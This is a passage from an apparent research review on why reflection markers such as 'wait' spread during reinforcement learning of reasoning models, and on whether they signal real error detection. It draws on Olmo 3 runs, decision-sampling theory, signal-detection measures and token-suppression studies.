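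A base model's use of "wait" is therefore not enough to predict what reinforcement learning will do with it. In runs from the same Olmo 3 base, the rate had risen by 58% after 400 steps under one recipe and fallen by 19% under another. Kou and colleagues tested only one difference between recipes separately, the KL penalty. They also planned runs that would vary the group size and add a length penalty, starting from a base model that already writes "wait", but did not carry them out. The effects of truncated responses, the choice of questions and how the loss is averaged on an existing "wait" habit have not been tested separately either.

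## Do markers rise because checking leads to correct answers?

An outcome reward strengthens whatever tends to come before a correct answer. If checks sometimes turn wrong answers into right ones, training should make both the checks and the words that introduce them more likely. Markers could then become more frequent without a reflection bonus or length bias, as "wait" did in the Olmo 3 zero-RL run.

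Checking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so it helps only when the model is wrong often enough, as Lin and colleagues' formula showed. If markers rise because checking helps, they should rise mainly on problems the model often gets wrong. In Olmo 3, however, "wait" increased most on the easy problems of GSM8K. The usefulness of checking could still explain this increase. The model could have learned the habit on harder questions and carried it over to easy ones, where training had little chance to correct it because the Olmo team had removed the questions that the base model always solved.

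### Credit for words that do nothing

Because all the tokens in a response share its advantage, training makes a useless word more likely whenever it happens to appear in a correct answer. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and a useless word appears once in each of four responses. By chance, at least three of those four will be correct in about 28% of such groups, and at least three will be wrong equally often. The resulting increases and decreases cancel out on average, but not exactly, so the word's frequency can drift, and nothing returns it to its starting value.

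Kou and colleagues call such a word a ritual. They compare it to what B. F. Skinner's pigeons did when they repeated whatever they had been doing when food happened to arrive. Larger groups should produce fewer rituals because they make the advantages less noisy, but no experiment has tested this for "wait". Drift is as likely to make a word rarer as more common, so by itself it doesn't explain increases in several separate runs well.

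Shared credit could also teach the model to recheck after "wait" without teaching it to write the word only when it has made a mistake. This could happen if "wait" usually leads to a recheck and rechecks sometimes help.

These possibilities lead to different predictions, which Kou and colleagues set out to test:

| What "wait" does | After errors and after correct steps | If someone inserts it after a correct step |
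|---|---|---|
| Reports a suspected error | It separates the two better as it spreads | Little changes |
| Triggers a revision, with or without an error | It follows more correct steps and separates the two no better | The model revises more, and increasingly so with training |
| Nothing (a ritual) | No reason for it to separate them better | Nothing changes |

### The decision-sampling theory

Zhao and colleagues formalize the usefulness explanation by treating a response as a series of attempts. After each attempt, the model either stops or tries again. The probability of a response with K attempts is

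P(response) = P(attempt 1) × … × P(attempt K) × P(try again after attempt 1) × … × P(try again after attempt K − 1) × P(stop after attempt K)

The logarithm of this product is a sum of terms for attempts and terms for decisions. The response's advantage multiplies both kinds equally, which Zhao and colleagues call balanced attribution. But it also multiplies the terms for useless words by the same amount, so balanced attribution alone doesn't guarantee better decisions.

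Trying again has to pay off. If the current answer has a chance q of being right, and trying again would end in a right answer with chance V, an outcome reward favours trying again only when q is less than V. The model therefore needs some ability to tell doubtful answers from sound ones. Zhao and colleagues' formula for overall accuracy shows why:

accuracy = s·c / (1 − s(1 − c) − (1 − s)w)

Here s is the chance that an attempt is correct, c the chance that the model stops after a correct attempt, and w the chance that it tries again after a wrong one. If the model can't tell correct attempts from wrong ones, it tries again equally often after either, so w = 1 − c and accuracy stays at s however often it retries. If s is 20%, c is 100% and w is 50%, accuracy rises to 33%.

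Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on multiplication with versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on examples that included reflection. They used four-digit by five-digit multiplication problems for training and numbers of other lengths for testing, with 100 test problems for each combination of lengths.

| Digits in the two numbers | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on reflection |
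|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 92% | 94% |
| 3 and 6 | 90% | 49% |
| 3 and 7 | 72% | 4% |
| 3 and 8 | 53% | 1% |
| 3 and 9 | 34% | 0% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning tried again after roughly 40–60% of its wrong answers, even on the hardest problems. Fewer than 20% of its first attempts on those problems were correct, so much of its 34% accuracy came from retrying. The fine-tuned model almost stopped rejecting wrong answers on the harder problems and mostly repeated its first attempt. But its first attempts also got worse faster than the other model's as problems got harder, so better decisions about when to retry don't explain the whole accuracy gap between the two models.

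Zhao and colleagues explain why fine-tuning fails by comparing it to a KL penalty with no reward to offset it. A decision in their model is a single token, while an attempt may contain hundreds, each adding to the penalty. They conclude that the penalty restrains attempts much more than decisions. But a decision to try again also leads to another long attempt, which adds more penalty, and this weakens the argument. The Olmo 3 zero-RL run had no KL penalty, so this part of the theory can't explain why "wait" became more common in that run.

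The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make retrying useful. But it measures how well the model decides, not whether those decisions cause markers to become more common.

### Does "wait" follow real errors?

Kou and colleagues' test with planted arithmetic errors, mentioned earlier, checks whether models write markers in response to mistakes. The researchers had checkpoints from the Olmo 3 zero-RL run continue solutions with and without an error, and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. Their main measure counted any of a set of markers that included "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "but", and they also reported "wait" separately.

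They summarized the results with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of solutions with an error in which a marker follows, and the false alarm rate is the same share for solutions without an error. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if markers are equally common in both cases and grows as they become more common after errors than after correct steps. The criterion, c, is lower when the model writes markers more readily overall.

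| Markers counted | Checkpoint | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | Base | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Whole set | Final | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" only | Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" only | Final | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Training made the model write markers more readily, and it also made the markers better at distinguishing errors from correct steps. Writing markers more readily can't explain the higher hit rate on its own. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while the share of correct steps followed by "wait" rose to 25.4%, "wait" would have followed only about 54% of errors, not the actual 73.7%.

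Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that "wait" would lose its connection to errors as it became more common. The result fits the idea that the word marks suspected errors and counts against the idea that it is only written out of ritual.

Two other training runs, in which reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, give some further support. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, sensitivity for the whole set rose from 0.82 to 1.02, and the rate of "wait" rose slightly. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think, sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.86, and the rate of "wait" fell slightly. Sensitivity and the marker rate moved in the same direction in all three runs, but three runs are too few to establish a relationship.

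Better error detection also doesn't prove that detection made the markers more common. The zero-RL model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%, and a model that is better at mathematics should notice more arithmetic errors regardless of why it writes "wait".

Much of the rise also remains unexplained. "Wait" became 2.5 times as common per token in the model's ordinary answers, but the share of test cases in which it appeared grew only 1.6-fold after errors and 1.3-fold after correct steps. The rest must come from repeated uses close together or from situations unlike those in the test, which covered only planted arithmetic errors.

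### Does writing "wait" cause a revision?

Kou and colleagues also ran their insertion test on checkpoints from the Olmo 3 zero-RL run, to see how the word affects the text that follows it. They used 300 partial solutions that ended in a correct step, and each checkpoint wrote four continuations after "Wait,", another marker or the neutral "Next,". An AI judge that couldn't see the inserted word decided whether the first three sentences revised the step.

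| Inserted text | Revisions, base model | Revisions, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that "Wait," triggers revisions, especially after training. The gap between "Wait," and "Next," grew from 6.7 to 15.3 percentage points. "Hold on," had about the same effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on one particular word.

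The judge was too unreliable to confirm this. Human annotators labelled 40 of the continuations, and the judge had caught only 26.8% of the revisions they found. With a second judge, the final gap was only about 6 points. The growth could also be partly an artefact. In the earlier audit, the judge's errors changed with the model's writing, so it may detect revisions more easily in the trained model's style.

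The measure based on changed values again showed no difference between "Wait," and "Next,", but it applied to only 128 of the 300 solutions and was as unreliable here as in the Qwen2.5-32B test. It is therefore still unclear whether the word "Wait" itself triggers revisions.

### Are responses with reflection more accurate?

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained self-reflection. They chose MATH questions on which at least one of eight responses contained self-reflection, sampled 100 responses to each question, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

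Each comparison was between responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain this result. "No more accurate" includes ties, which are likely on questions that R1-Zero almost always solves. On slightly more than half the questions, the responses with reflection were more accurate.

Comparisons like this can still make reflection look useless or harmful when it helps, because a model may reflect mainly after making a mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts contain a mistake. The model reflects in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 attempts without one. Reflection fixes half of the mistakes in the attempts where it occurs and introduces no new ones.

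| Attempts | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Without reflection | 68 | 64 | 94% |
| All | 100 | 88 | 88% |

The attempts with reflection are much less accurate, but without reflection only 80 of the 100 would have been correct. An outcome reward would favour reflection here, provided that the model can recognize when it is needed.

The same problem affects a larger study that followed models through training, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They searched more than a million reasoning traces for changes of approach partway through. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest Qwen model also on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a change only if the trace passed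 a filter for verbal cues.

Only about 6.31% of the traces contained such a change. The changes did not become more common with training, and traces with them were usually less accurate. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found almost no true "aha moments", which they defined by three conditions: every earlier checkpoint failed on the problem, those checkpoints rarely changed approach, and at the current checkpoint, traces with a change were more accurate than traces overall.

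They interpret the changes of approach as signs of instability rather than self-correction. The lower accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a struggling model is more likely to change approach. The absence of growth is also compatible with the usefulness explanation, which predicts more reflection only where it helps. Training raised these models' accuracy on MATH-500 by only 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with about 33 in the Olmo 3 zero-RL run, so useful checking may have had little opportunity to develop.

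In a separate experiment, after a model had answered, the researchers asked again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Reconsidering when entropy was high raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points. Models can therefore benefit from reconsidering even if their spontaneous changes of approach seldom help. However, the second request also gave the model another attempt, so the wording may not account for the whole gain.

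### Blocking the words

Preventing a model from writing markers avoids some of these comparison problems, because the same model can answer the same questions with and without them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* does this with a method called NoWait, which blocks obvious markers as well as everyday words such as "but", "now" and "other".

The paper's main result is that reasoning became 27–51% shorter without a loss of usefulness. On written mathematics problems, the reductions were smaller (13–31%), and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

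| Model | Reduction in length | Accuracy change, AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 16–31% | +4.3 points | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 23–28% | +6.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13–16% | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, shortened its reasoning the most, by 40–60%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.3 points. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, lost more than 12 points of accuracy on AIME 2025. The paper attributes this to imitation, which may leave a model dependent on the structure of the traces it copied. Size could also matter, because these models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, while the more robust Qwen3 model has 32 billion.

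The models still checked their work when the words were blocked. In one published example, Qwen3-32B rejected an invalid solution and tested its final answer in both original equations without using any of the blocked words. In its unrestricted response, it kept interrupting itself and worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined this remaining reflection more systematically. They tested two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on R1's traces, and used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether each response verified or reconsidered anything. When they blocked a broad list of markers, the larger model still reflected in many responses, and on GSM8K almost none of its reflective responses stopped being reflective. In one GSM8K response,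 the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", then reread the problem and changed its answer.

Asking a model to avoid the words had less predictable effects. It made "wait" more common in some cases, but on GSM8K it removed much of the larger model's reflection.

Blocking the markers had mixed effects on accuracy. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K but rose from 21.6% to 23.4% on AIME 2024, while the smaller model's fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME. Blocking randomly chosen ordinary words generally gave worse results than blocking markers, so the markers seem easier to do without than other words.

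Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which may have made suppression look better than it was. Long attempts at AIME problems often need more tokens than that, and Deng and colleagues had measured 48.3% for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Under a tight limit, fewer interruptions can raise accuracy by letting the model finish. NoWait allowed 32,768 tokens, which could help explain why it found large losses on AIME in models trained by imitation, while Yu and colleagues found a small gain.

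### Why a dispensable word may once have been useful

Suppressing a word tests how much it helps a finished model, which can differ from how much it helped during training. Suppose that early in a run, writing "wait" at a certain point raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. Training then makes the model write "wait" more often, but it also improves the rest of the model's reasoning. Later the model may get the step right the first time and succeed 90% of the time with or without "wait".

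The difference in reward is then zero, so on average training neither raises nor lowers the word's probability. An outcome reward doesn't penalize extra tokens unless the response hits the length limit, so the word can remain common after it has stopped helping. A researcher who blocked the word at that point would find no loss of accuracy, whether or not it had helped earlier.

Suppressing a word also only tests it against whatever the model writes instead. If the model can start the same check with "let me recompute", suppressing "wait" may not lower accuracy even though the check is valuable.
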